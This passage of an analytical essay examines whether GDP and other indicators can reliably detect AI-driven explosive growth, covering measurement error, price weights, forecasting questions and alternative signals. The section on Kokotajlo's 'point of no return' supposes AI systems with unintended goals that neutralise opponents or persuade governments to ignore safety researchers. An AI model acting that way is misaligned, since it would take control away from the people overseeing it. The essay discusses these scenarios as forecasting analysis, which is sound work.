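| 1900–2000 | 1.36% | 1.59% | 2.97% | 46% |

Population's true share before 1800 could be higher, since De Long inferred the rise in income. The usual explanation is Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus. When farming improved, more children survived, and the extra people ate the extra food. Wages recovered when population fell, as they did in Europe after the Black Death. (Roodman's series misses this. He filled the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income rises and falls with population, so income drops slightly between 1300 and 1400.)

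Income per person has therefore followed a different path from total output. It stayed within a narrow range for thousands of years, then took off in the nineteenth century. In the richest countries, it has grown at a fairly constant rate of near 2% a year for about 150 years, without the acceleration in Roodman's curve. American growth per person has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820, and *Secular bipolar growth rate of the real US GDP per capita* (2016) describes a trend of 1.9 to 2% that persisted through two world wars and several financial crashes.

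Roodman's model failed badly when he fitted it to income per person. The typical simulated history reached infinite income by 6600 BC, because a smooth curve of this kind can't easily produce thousands of years of flat income followed by a sudden rise. The model's good fit to total output depends heavily on population.

Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains how growth could speed up for much of history and then hold steady. If new ideas get harder to find, a population growing at a constant rate can sustain only constant growth in income. Growth had sped up because more output supported more people, who found more ideas. This feedback weakened from the late nineteenth century as richer families began having fewer children, so these models predict steady growth since then. AI could restore the feedback if machines found new ideas as the extra people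 once did.

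## How much error a claim of tenfold growth can bear

De Long's allowance for new goods multiplies growth since 1800 by four, but this adds only 0.7 percentage points a year because it is spread over two centuries. Over ten years, the same factor would add about 15 points a year, enough to make an ordinary economy look halfway to explosive growth. Whether an error undermines a claim of tenfold growth therefore depends on the error's pattern as well as its size. Statisticians can miss a similar amount of growth every year, get the level of output badly wrong once, or weight goods in a way that makes a small change look enormous.

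### Missing the same amount every year

Suppose measured growth rises from 2% to 20%, but statisticians miss 1.5 points of growth every year. True growth then rises from 3.5% to 21.5%, about a sixfold increase. The difference is 18 points either way, but the ratio falls because 1.5 points is a much larger fraction of 2% than of 20%.

| Growth missed every year | True growth before | True growth after | Acceleration |
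|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 20% | 10 times |
| 0.5 points | 2.5% | 20.5% | 8.2 times |
| 1 point | 3% | 21% | 7 times |
| 1.5 points | 3.5% | 21.5% | 6.1 times |
| 16 points | 18% | 36% | 2 times |

The evidence on quality and free services suggests that official figures understate annual growth by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, so a measured tenfold acceleration would actually be seven- to ninefold. For the true acceleration to be only twofold, statisticians would already have to be missing 16 points of growth a year. Nobody proposes an error close to that size, which would mean that true output is doubling about every four years today.

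The bias might also increase as growth speeds up. If statisticians always miss a fifth of true growth, measured rates of 2% and 20% correspond to true rates of 2.5% and 25%, and the acceleration is still tenfold. If AI makes them miss a larger fraction, the true acceleration is bigger than the measured one, so missed growth can hide an acceleration but can't create a false one.

A steady bias matters more when the starting rate is very low, as in the historical comparisons. In De Long's figures without the allowance, twentieth-century growth was 39 times the rate between AD 1 and 1500. Adding a quarter of a percentage point to both annual rates lowers the ratio to just under ten. But over those first fifteen centuries, the added growth would compound to about a fortyfold improvement in goods, which is hard to believe.

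### Getting the level wrong once

If statisticians overstate output after *t* years by a factor of *F*, the apparent average annual growth factor is too high by a factor of *F*^(1/*t*). The table shows this for *F* = 4.

| Length of the period | Annual growth the error creates by itself | True annual growth if the measured rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 32% | −1.5% |
| 10 years | 15% | 13% |
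| 25 years | 5.7% | 23% |
| 50 years | 2.8% | 26% |

A fourfold error in the level of GDP could account for all of a measured 30% annual growth rate over five years. Most modern errors are much smaller, and smaller errors require fewer years of data to rule out. To be confident that a measured 30% is really at least 20%, a forecaster needs about 17 years of data if the level could be wrong by a factor of four, five years if it could be wrong by a half, and little more than one year if it could be wrong by a tenth.

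Averaging over a long period also dilutes a genuine burst of growth. If output rose tenfold in ten years and then went back to growing at 3% a year, average annual growth would be 26% over the ten years but only about 12% over twenty-five.

### How much official figures change

Revisions to published GDP give some idea of how large ordinary errors are. BEA (2026) compared its first estimate of real growth for each quarter from 2000 to 2024 with the estimate it published two months later, and found an average change of 0.52 percentage points. Later changes are larger because the agency periodically adds more complete data and adopts better methods. BEA (2023) found an average difference of 1.2 points between the first and latest estimates, although the early estimates got the direction of change right 95% of the time.

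Those are quarterly changes at annual rates, so they overstate how much growth over a whole year is revised. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, found that annual real growth changed by an average of only 0.37 percentage points in either direction between the early estimate and the latest one. Upward and downward changes nearly cancelled, averaging −0.06 points, so these errors don't accumulate over a decade as a steady bias does.

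An error of 0.37 percentage points is trivial next to a rise of 18 points, but it matters more for the starting rate. If the starting rate was really 1.6% or 2.4% instead of 2%, a rise to 20% is roughly a twelvefold or an eightfold increase. The starting rate should therefore be an average over several years.

GDP figures can be inaccurate even when revisions to them are small. As Fixler and colleagues explain, nobody can observe the true value of GDP, so revisions show only how far estimates move as information arrives. Revisions will miss any improvement in quality that no survey ever picks up.

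Revisions would probably also be larger in a faster economy. They were unusually large in the early quarters of the Great Recession and the pandemic. Over the whole period, the standard deviation of revisions to the first quarterly estimates was about 30% of the standard deviation of growth itself. If that proportion held in an economy whose growth had just jumped by 18 points, first estimates could easily be wrong by 5 points. This is a crude extrapolation, but even an error that large would leave 20% growth between 15% and 25%.

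### Ireland's 26% and Guyana's 62%

In March 2016 the *Quarterly National Accounts* (2016) from Ireland's Central Statistics Office gave a preliminary figure of 7.8% for GDP growth in 2015. Four months later the office raised it to 26.3%. This revision of 18.5 percentage points was fifty times the usual revision to a year of American growth.

Several multinational companies had moved intellectual property, such as patents, to Ireland, where corporation tax was low. Production that used this property then counted towards Irish GDP, even when contractors made the goods abroad. The Central Statistics Office attributes the jump to "a very small number of companies". Other Irish figures for the same year look ordinary. Those in the table come from the Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) and a note by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development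 (OECD, 2016).

| Ireland, 2015 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Real GDP | 26.3% |
| GDP in current prices | 32.4% |
| Volume of retail sales | 8.2% |
| Net national income, in current prices | 6.4% |
| Household disposable income, adjusted for prices | 4.6% |
| Personal consumption | 4.5% |
| Employment | 2.6% |

The OECD defended the GDP figure. It argued that Irish GDP would have risen just as much if a company already based in Ireland had bought the same property and used it in production, and few people would have called that growth unreal. The Irish government said in a written answer to parliament that the companies' changes had "little, if any, impact on actual output" and greatly exaggerated the economy's size (Oireachtas, 2016). The OECD is right about the accounting rules, but the government's point is what matters for a claim about productive capacity, because moving the patents did not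 make them more useful.

World totals avoid this problem as long as statisticians in other countries record the losses that match Ireland's gain. Averaging over several years also helps. If Ireland's true growth in 2015 were 7.8%, using the revised figure instead would raise average annual growth over ten years by only about 1.6 percentage points.

Guyana is a different sort of false positive, because its output really rose. The country started extracting oil at the end of 2019. The International Monetary Fund's annual review, IMF (2023), reported that the economy had since tripled and that real GDP had grown 62.3% in 2022, the fastest rate in the world. Most of this growth came from one product, oil. IMF (2022) had expected oil GDP to more than double that year.

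Guyana's growth stayed high for several years, so waiting for more data wouldn't have exposed it as a special case. The IMF's *Guyana Staff Concluding Statement of the 2023 Article IV Mission* (2023) forecast another 38% for 2023. Growth averaged 47% a year from 2022, according to the Guyana High Commission in South Africa's *Guyana leads in economic growth amid expanding oil, infrastructure boom*, which summarises a later IMF report. In 2024, oil GDP rose by nearly 58% and the rest of the economy by over 13%. The non-oil growth is also fast, but it's less than a quarter of the oil figure, and public investment contributed to the boom.

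Guyana's growth has little effect on gross world product (GWP), because a country that produces one five-thousandth of the world's output and grows by 60% adds about 0.01 percentage points to GWP growth. New oil fields also can't open everywhere at once, whereas a technology that makes labour abundant could in principle spread to every country.

### Weights without an upper limit

Bad price weights can distort measured growth even in world totals and over long periods. In Trammell's example, the oceans turn into free orange juice. If juice was 0.01% of spending and its quantity rises a billionfold, total output becomes about 100,000 times as large with juice valued at its old price, but doesn't change with juice valued at its new price of zero. The jump at the old price also appears in world totals, because the whole world shares the juice. Averaged over 25 years, it is still growth of 58%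 a year, and a larger increase in juice would give a higher rate.

A Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of growth measured at old prices and at new prices, would show output rising about 316-fold if the whole change happened in one step. Chaining many small steps would give far less, since juice's weight in the index would fall as it became cheaper. In practice statisticians would also count only the juice that people bought, and they might buy none. The mistake is therefore most tempting for someone who values a booming product at a fixed early price, as in the calculation that put American AI output in 2025 at the size of the US economy.

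Chaining doesn't remove the problem completely, because chained growth still depends on the order of events, as Trammell told Epoch AI. In the example of the wine and bread drinkers, suppose wine output rises by 10% while wine drinkers have 80% of income, then returns to its old level while they have only 20%. Measured GDP rises by about 8% and then falls by about 2%, ending roughly 6% higher although the economy is making exactly what it made before. After forty such cycles, measured GDP is about ten times as large, with no change in what the economy makes.

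The example shows that no general margin of error covers the choice of weights, so assessing a particular boom requires checking which goods grew and how their prices changed. No real economy behaves like the example, and it is no reason to think that published world growth is badly wrong.

### When a coarse measure is good enough

If the quantity of every good rises by at least 20%, GDP growth is at least 20% at old prices, new prices or any others. This is because GDP growth is a weighted average of the growth in each good, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. There is therefore no need to settle which index is best.

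That is more than a forecaster needs. Suppose that goods whose output grows by at least 25% a year make up four-fifths of spending at both the start and the end of the year, and that output of everything else doesn't fall. Growth is then at least 20% at start-of-year prices and 19% at end-of-year prices. These minimums hold only while the fast-growing goods keep their share of spending, and spending may shift towards the slow-growing goods. If the slow-growing goods' share rises from a fifth to a half, growth at start-of-year prices could be as low as 12.5%.

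A claim of tenfold growth can therefore rest on a fairly rough measure if growth is high at both old and new prices, covers most categories of goods, appears in the world total and lasts several years. The categories should include what households consume, because otherwise a boom in machines that build machines might count as tenfold growth.

| Case | Measured growth | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|
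| Ireland, 2015 | 26% | most categories, worldwide, several years |
| Guyana, from 2022 | 47% a year | most categories, worldwide |
| Free orange juice | no limit at old prices | new prices, most categories |
| Computing and care | 48% a year at old prices, 8% at new | new prices, most categories |
| Machines make 30% more of everything each year, worldwide | 30% a year | none |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. As in the string quartet example, new goods could hold measured growth down even while the output of every older good rose enormously. Meeting the conditions is good evidence that productive capacity has jumped, but failing to meet them is much weaker evidence that it hasn't.

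### What a forecast adds

An economist can recalculate growth at old and new prices after a boom, but a forecaster can't, because the new prices and many of the new goods don't exist yet. Most models of explosive growth avoid this difficulty by having only one good (or tastes that make many goods behave like one). Growth in that good is growth in everything, so the conditions about prices and categories hold by assumption.

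A model's forecast of 30% growth therefore applies to published GDP only if people keep wanting the same mix of goods, or if output of whatever they want instead grows as fast.

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a version of this worry. Doubling the output of existing goods is useful when the population doubles, because the new people want the same things as everyone else. But when AI workers multiply, the extra output has to go to the same humans, who may want better services and not just more of them. They reply, much as Davidson did, that output could grow enormously just by raising everyone to the living standard of the richest, which would take no new technology if resources allowed.

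That is a reasonable answer for the first decade or so, but the one-good assumption gets steadily weaker as a boom goes on. After 25 years of 30% growth, an economy is about 700 times as large, and Trammell says he has no idea how people that rich would choose between more of the old goods and a greater variety of new ones.

Forecasters also have to separate a lasting rise in growth from a one-time gain in output. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, machines take over 90% of tasks and do them almost without limit, and all other resources move to the remaining tenth. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half, output rises a hundredfold. Growth averages more than 30% a year if this rise takes less than about 17 years, but under 10% if it takes fifty. A hundredfold rise also requires an enormous supply of machine labour. If AI adds only nine times the existing input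 to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

### Between 3.5% and 30%

The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 3.5% a year for 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid. Could a forecaster who expects 30% be describing the same future but measuring it differently?

A steady bias can't reconcile measured growth of 3.5% with a claim of tenfold growth. Even if statisticians missed a full percentage point every year, true growth would be only 4.5%. For an error in the level of output to explain the gap, they would have to be overlooking about two-thirds of American output by the end of the five years. The choice of weights could explain it in principle, since different weights produced both 8% and 48% in the computing example.

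There's little sign that the economists were thinking about weights. Their reasons were mostly about production: slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Karger and colleagues report that the economists' 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%, well below 30%. The two camps mainly disagree about how much the economy will produce, and a better price index wouldn't settle that.

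Measurement error is a bigger problem for the economists' forecast than for the explosive one. Their median is 2.5% without any assumption about AI progress, and one point higher with rapid progress. If AI also added one point of growth that statisticians miss, through free services and better products, the true acceleration would be twice the forecast one. The same extra point would hardly change a forecast of 30%.

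Other forecasts fall in between. In a podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed growth of around 10% a year by 2035, which they expected economists to find insane and AI researchers to find timid. A rise from 2.5% to 10% is a fourfold acceleration, or about threefold if both figures are one point too low. Overstating output by half at the end of a decade would add about 4 points to measured annual growth, more than half of the increase. Testing a claim of 10% growth therefore requires better data than testing a claim of 30%.

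### Trammell's odds

Trammell has put rough numbers on how high measured growth might go. He gives an even chance that GDP growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, and builds the estimate from two parts:

1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

The one-third is the probability he gives to something in fixed supply permanently holding GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. In the other two-thirds of cases, machines automate everything, or at least enough that nothing else holds growth back. For those cases, he puts the middle half of his probability between 1 and 12 orders of magnitude above today's growth rate. That leaves a quarter of the probability in those cases below a tenfold increase, which gives the second term.

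He defines a "peak" rate as one that lasts while output grows at least tenfold, which takes about nine years at 30%, so a brief jump like Ireland's doesn't count.

Trammell doesn't claim precision, and the total depends heavily on the first number. The total would be 40% with a one-in-five chance of a permanent bottleneck, and about 63% with an even chance. Some of the bottlenecks also come from how GDP weights goods. Trammell notes that banning human labour or the renting of natural beaches would make GDP growth explode again, though people would be worse off. The only constraints a ban couldn't remove are natural resources needed for production and some aspects of government. An even chance of a modest peak in GDP growth therefore shouldn't be read as the chance of modest technological change.

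The upper end of Trammell's range is hard to interpret. His central case under full automation is growth 6 or 7 orders of magnitude above today's, based on octopuses that can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. As an annual percentage, that is about 8 million times a growth rate of 3%, or nearly 7 orders of magnitude. But the octopus population doubles about every twenty days, and its continuously compounded growth rate is only about 400 times today's, or fewer than 3 orders of magnitude. If the top of his range is an annual percentage, output would double about every ten days. The choice of convention matters much less for growth of 30%.

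### Naming the series in a forecasting question

A question about explosive growth needs a threshold, a period and a named set of figures. Questions on the forecasting site Metaculus differ in the first two. *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* asks when world real GDP will first be 25% higher than in every previous year, relative to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Like Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, this excludes recoveries from a slump. Barnett's *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* asks about growth of at least 30% in any one of the following fifteen years. *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) uses a longer period and a much lower threshold.

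One way to compare these is by how much statisticians would have to overstate output, in a single error, for the question to resolve "yes" while the economy was still growing at 3%.

| Test | Overstatement needed |
|---|---|
| 25% growth in one year | 21% |
| 30% growth in one year | 26% |
| 6% average over ten years | 33% |
| 20% average over five years | 115% |
| 30% average over ten years | 926% |

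The ten-year question is only slightly less vulnerable to error than the single-year ones because its threshold is so low. A long period helps most when the threshold is also high.

A forecasting question should say who publishes the figures and which edition counts, since a question about Irish growth in 2015 would have had one answer in March 2016 and another in July. The question should also specify total or per-person output, market or purchasing-power exchange rates, and annual or continuous compounding. Most important, it should state which prices set the weights and how often the weights change. American growth in 1998 was ordinary, but it comes out at 37% when calculated with prices from an old enough base year.

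A reasonable forecasting question might be whether world real GDP, at purchasing-power exchange rates, will grow by an average of at least 20% a year over five consecutive years, according to figures that a named agency publishes two years after the period ends. Growth could be required to meet that threshold at both the first year's prices and the last year's. The question also needs a rule in case statisticians stop keeping up with new products, such as resolving as "unknown" instead of "no".

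## GDP as a warning sign, and the indicators proposed beside it

If a forecasting question requires five years of fast growth and two more years for revised figures, it resolves seven years after a boom begins. That delay is fine for settling a bet, but it makes GDP a poor warning sign. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the event people most need to foresee could happen before output accelerates at all, so even perfect figures, published instantly, might give no warning.

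### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo's "point of no return" is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come years before any visible disaster. For example, a company might train a system with goals it didn't intend, and officials might wrongly accept that the company's safety methods had worked. This would not immediately change GDP.

A boom and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, each after a delay:

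date of boom = date AI becomes able to speed up the economy + time to deploy it

date of no return = date AI becomes able to take control out of people's hands + time to do so

The dates will be close only if the capabilities arrive together and the delays are similar, or if the differences happen to cancel. Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects this has to argue for it. He also compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, because both involve predicting a cause from its effect.

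He gives several reasons why the boom might come later. Automating ordinary jobs requires AI that costs less than workers, but a political faction seeking power might find a single system cheap at $1 million a day. Speeding up the world economy also requires designing products and building factories, and conquest can be faster than that, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might not need to conquer anything if its only opponents are a few worried researchers, because it could win by helping to persuade governments to keep ignoring them. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market, or regulation might hold back commercial uses until AI is powerful enough to get around it.

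These possibilities show that the two dates could be far apart, but not which is likely to come first. Kokotajlo lists only ways for the point of no return to come early, and one could make a similar list of ways for it to come late. In the essay he says that it could also come years after growth accelerates, but in a later review of the essay he says it will probably come before.

### Two scenarios that GDP would misclassify

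Kokotajlo also objects to Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He would call a takeoff slow if the period before the point of no return gives people a good chance to respond. The signs he looks for include smaller AI failures that people can learn from, widespread alarm, and capabilities spread across many projects and systems.

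In one of his scenarios, weak AI systems are very profitable and everyone can see the danger growing, but new technology takes years to spread through the economy. A powerful system passes the point of no return during that delay. By the time the earlier inventions are in wide use, much better ones exist, and world growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. The takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though people had years of warning.

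In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and quickly builds an AI system as capable as a person. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, so few employers would replace anyone with it. But it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Economic growth then speeds up gradually as costs fall, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, although people have little time to react.

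### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo cites the European conquest of much of the world as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He argues that by then other peoples had lost most of their chance to change the outcome. Yet in Roodman's data, world output in 1700 still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

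De Long's figures are less favourable to Kokotajlo. Without the allowance for new goods, they show world growth of about 0.1% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700, so growth was about three times as fast during the conquests as before them. But growth of 0.3% a year adds only about 9% in thirty years, which nobody alive at the time could have recognised as a warning. The conquests may also have caused part of the increase, since they brought American crops to the rest of the world. The precedent still supports Kokotajlo's main point, though he acknowledges that it is a loose analogy for AI.

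### Christiano's reply

Christiano read the argument and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Christiano also objected to the conquest precedent. Kokotajlo took the objection seriously but did not change his overall view.

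A good economic argument supports Christiano's reply. If weak AI could add trillions of dollars to output, companies would have a strong reason to use it immediately, but Kokotajlo's first scenario requires them to leave much of that money unclaimed for years.

Trammell gives one reason why they might. In his interview with Epoch AI, he describes an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, whose job that day included writing him an email and then discussing it with him on a call. An AI system might write the email faster, but if it can't also take the call, Mishkin has to study the email before she can discuss it, and writing it herself would be quicker. AI that can do half of her work therefore adds nothing until it can do the other half. If many jobs are like this, gains in output will come later and more suddenly than a count of automated tasks suggests.

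### What 2025 and 2026 add

Kokotajlo had heard people argue that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should also give world GDP growth a nearly 50% chance of reaching 8% by 2025. Growth in 2025 was about 3%. Someone who relied on that test would have concluded that transformative AI was further away, but Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than twentyfold that year.

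In a July note on AI indicators, the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs of broad transformation in output and employment, and the real effects were concentrated in certain parts of the economy. Young workers may be one of the affected groups. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) used payroll records from 25,000 American firms to track employment after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

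| Annual change in employment | Occupations most exposed to AI | Occupations least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| All workers | +1.1% | +2.0% |

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in these firms, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total. AI may not have caused the fall in junior hiring. The lab cites a Danish study that found the same age pattern whether or not employers encouraged AI use, and another that attributes the fall to remote work.

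These figures support Kokotajlo's claim that GDP can lag far behind AI's capabilities, but they don't test his claim that the point of no return will come before a boom. Companies have put AI into wide use while it is still improving, as Christiano expected, but that has not yet produced the faster growth he expects to come first.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of a boom in other economic statistics. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses "singularity" to mean a point after which computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment), and its central equation is

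output growth = α × growth in effective capital + (1 − α) × growth in labour

where α is capital's share of income and "effective" means adjusted for how productive the capital is. If labour is constant and effective capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 4% when α is 0.4 and by 8% when α is 0.8. The larger output then pays for more capital, which raises growth again.

This process produces runaway growth only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, so that capital takes a rising share of income as it becomes abundant. Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of 1.25, with technology making capital 10% more productive each year. Growth passed 20% a year when capital's share reached about 80%, and became explosive after about seventy years.

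The table compares his findings, based mostly on data up to about 2015, with the latest ratings in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which Trammell helped develop.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Unclear | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
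| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, slowly | Mild or strong, depending on the series |
| Productivity growth missed by statistics rises | No | Not tracked |

Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year from around 40%, so Nordhaus estimated that it would not reach 80% until about 2100. That projection is weak evidence against an earlier singularity because it extends the past trend in a straight line, while the model predicts acceleration. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the article, also objected that the tests rely on a fairly small amount of recent data and a very particular model of technological change.

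One of the tests, a rising ratio of capital to output, may be misleading. In the model of machines that build machines, output is *AK*, so the ratio is 1/*A*, which falls as the machines improve. The Stanford lab leaves this test out because capital might accumulate early in a transition and then become much more productive.

Trammell told Epoch AI in 2025 that he had updated Nordhaus's series, added some similar ones, and found them all as flat as before. This was slightly imprecise, since two of Nordhaus's six tests had been weakly positive. By July 2026 the Stanford lab rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of transformation and two as strong evidence, but it still saw no decisive evidence overall.

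The change from "flat" to "strong evidence" is probably due more to the rating method than to AI. For each series, the lab simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. It calls the evidence strong if the actual figure is at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations, and mild if between the 80th and the 95th. A series that simply kept rising after 2010 can therefore count as strong evidence. The two series rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are both continuing long upward trends.

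If all twelve series were flat, about 2.4 would be rated mild or strong by chance alone, and another 2.4 would be rated as contradicting a transformation. In fact, six were rated mild or strong and none were rated as contradicting one. This is suggestive, but several of the series overlap, and a common cause unrelated to AI could move them together.

Another problem with these tests is that they come late. Trammell compares them to a weather forecaster who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining. They would be especially late if AI improved its own software very quickly before it affected the rest of the economy, which is close to what Kokotajlo fears. If AI spread through the economy gradually, the tests could give some useful warning.

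### Capital's share along the supply chain

A company can spend very little on wages and still depend on a lot of human work, because its suppliers employ people too. Trammell therefore traces each dollar spent on a product back through the supply chain and asks how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers.

In his example, a customer pays $5 for a coffee. The café pays $1 to its staff, keeps $1 for its owners and spends $3 on beans, cups and other inputs. Suppose, for simplicity, that the café buys all its inputs from farms. Out of each dollar they receive, the farms pay 30 cents to workers and 30 cents to owners, and spend 40 cents on supplies from other farms. The farms' full capital share *n* then satisfies

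*n* = 0.3 + 0.4*n*

which gives *n* = 0.5. The café's full share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or also 0.5. Only a fifth of the price goes to the café's own staff, but half of it goes to workers somewhere. Statistical agencies publish tables of what industries buy from each other, and economists can solve the same kind of equation for all of them at once.

At a share of 100%, no part of the price would pay for human work. Trammell says production of such a good could continue even if everyone on Earth died. A government with a fully automated supply of military drones might need much less support from its population. For computer chips, a rising share could be an early sign of wider automation, because chips would help automate other industries.

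The figures have hardly changed. Trammell found that capital and labour had roughly equal shares in the semiconductor industry throughout the available data. He had to use figures published only every five years, so they are always out of date. The Stanford lab's series for capital's share in the broader electronics industry was flat or falling slightly in July 2026, and the highest capital share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

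This measure can also give false alarms. If a chip company with few competitors doubles its profit margin, capital's share rises even though machines have taken over no new work. An industry average can also hide one fully automated factory. Trammell adds that he looked only at the United States, and that some other countries, such as Japan, have already automated more in many industries.

### Energy use

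Measuring total energy use requires no price weights, because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whatever it costs or is used for. The total therefore doesn't depend on the order in which goods appeared. Trammell suggests it as a measure of how quickly civilisation is using up its available physical resources, including those beyond Earth.

In the Stanford lab's July ratings, growth in total American energy consumption was close to its historical average. Growth in electricity generation was slightly above its average, which the lab counted as mild evidence of transformation.

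Energy use is a poor measure of what people get from those resources. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the early computer ENIAC. The same problem appears with AI over a much shorter period. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, quality-adjusted AI output grew far faster than physical computing, so a forecaster who followed only data centres' power use would miss most of the increase. Kokotajlo's expensive AI adviser to a political faction might not show up in national energy figures.

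### How fast industry can double

Another physical measure is the time an industrial base needs to build a second one of the same size, which is 2.6 years at 30% annual growth. Price weights don't affect this measure if the new factories and machines come in the same mix as the old ones.

Growth estimates for a fully automated economy are much higher. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US tables of purchases between industries to estimate that physical output would double about once a year. Trammell cites Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who argue that superintelligent robots told to multiply as fast as possible could probably approach the octopus's rate, doubling about every twenty days, before natural resource limits stopped them.

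No such economy exists, so the closest current indicator is robot production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, or 26% growth a year. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that number has been doubling every six months. The supply of high-precision gears currently limits production to around 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, production would reach that limit after five more doublings, in about two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

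So far, these numbers are a poor measure of machines building machines, because people still do much of the work of making robots. Car production also grew very fast in its early years without leading to an industrial explosion. Robot production is more informative alongside capital's share of the robot supply chain, which would show how close robots are to reproducing without human labour. The doubling time would then show how fast they could do it. Even together, the two measures would miss a point of no return that came about through persuasion or politics.

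### Interest rates

Every indicator so far describes something that has already happened, but interest rates depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

*r* = δ + γ*g*

where *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, δ is people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. With δ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% implies 21%. Rates might also rise because automation makes new machines more profitable, so companies would pay more to borrow.

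The June 2026 edition of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated ten-year American real interest rates as neutral, and the July edition rated them as mild evidence. The change is small, since both editions describe rates as elevated but not clearly outside their historical range.

The formula also shows how interest rates could fail as a signal. Suppose AI creates so many attractive new products that an extra dollar stays almost as valuable to people as they get richer, and γ is only 0.1. Expected growth of 20% then implies an interest rate of 3%, the same as ordinary growth in the first example. Trammell's argument about new goods therefore applies to interest rates as well as GDP.

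High interest rates are ambiguous too. Government borrowing can raise them, and so can fear of a catastrophe, because people who don't expect to live to spend their savings have no reason to save. Low rates show only that investors don't expect a boom, and investors can be wrong. Still, if investors' expectations are reasonable, rates could move years before GDP does.

### Well-being and the value of a statistical life

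Trammell and Jones combine interest rates with what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life (VSL).

Someone will pay more for safety if life is better or if money matters less to them. Trammell and Jones use this to work backwards from the VSL to well-being:

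lifetime well-being = VSL × value of an extra dollar

Nobody can observe the value of an extra dollar, but interest rates reveal how it changes. If people are willing to save a dollar at 5% interest, then $1.05 next year must be worth about as much to them as $1 now, after allowing for their impatience. So

growth in well-being = growth in VSL − interest rate + impatience

All of this works in ordinary dollars, without a price index, so new goods, better quality and free services need no separate correction. GDP-B, by contrast, requires surveys about each free good.

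Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, applies the method to the United States from 1940 to 2024. His figures imply that the VSL rose about 131-fold in dollars, while $1 kept in short-term government debt grew to $19.65. If people are not impatient, lifetime well-being rose about 6.7-fold (131/19.65). If their impatience is 2% a year, it rose about 36-fold. A conventional calculation from real consumption gives only a 1.9-fold rise in well-being per year of life.

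Trammell puts more trust in the period from 1940 to 1980, for which two economists used the same method throughout to estimate the VSL of young American men. As a check, he assumed no impatience and a safe return of about 7% a year, far above what savers earned. Well-being still rose by 61%, compared with 46% in the conventional calculation.

The longer comparison depends heavily on the choice of interest rate. Trammell and Jones estimate that lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. But if the right interest rate is 4 percentage points higher than the rate on short-term government debt, well-being fell by more than half. A measure this uncertain over eight decades is of little use for judging a single year.

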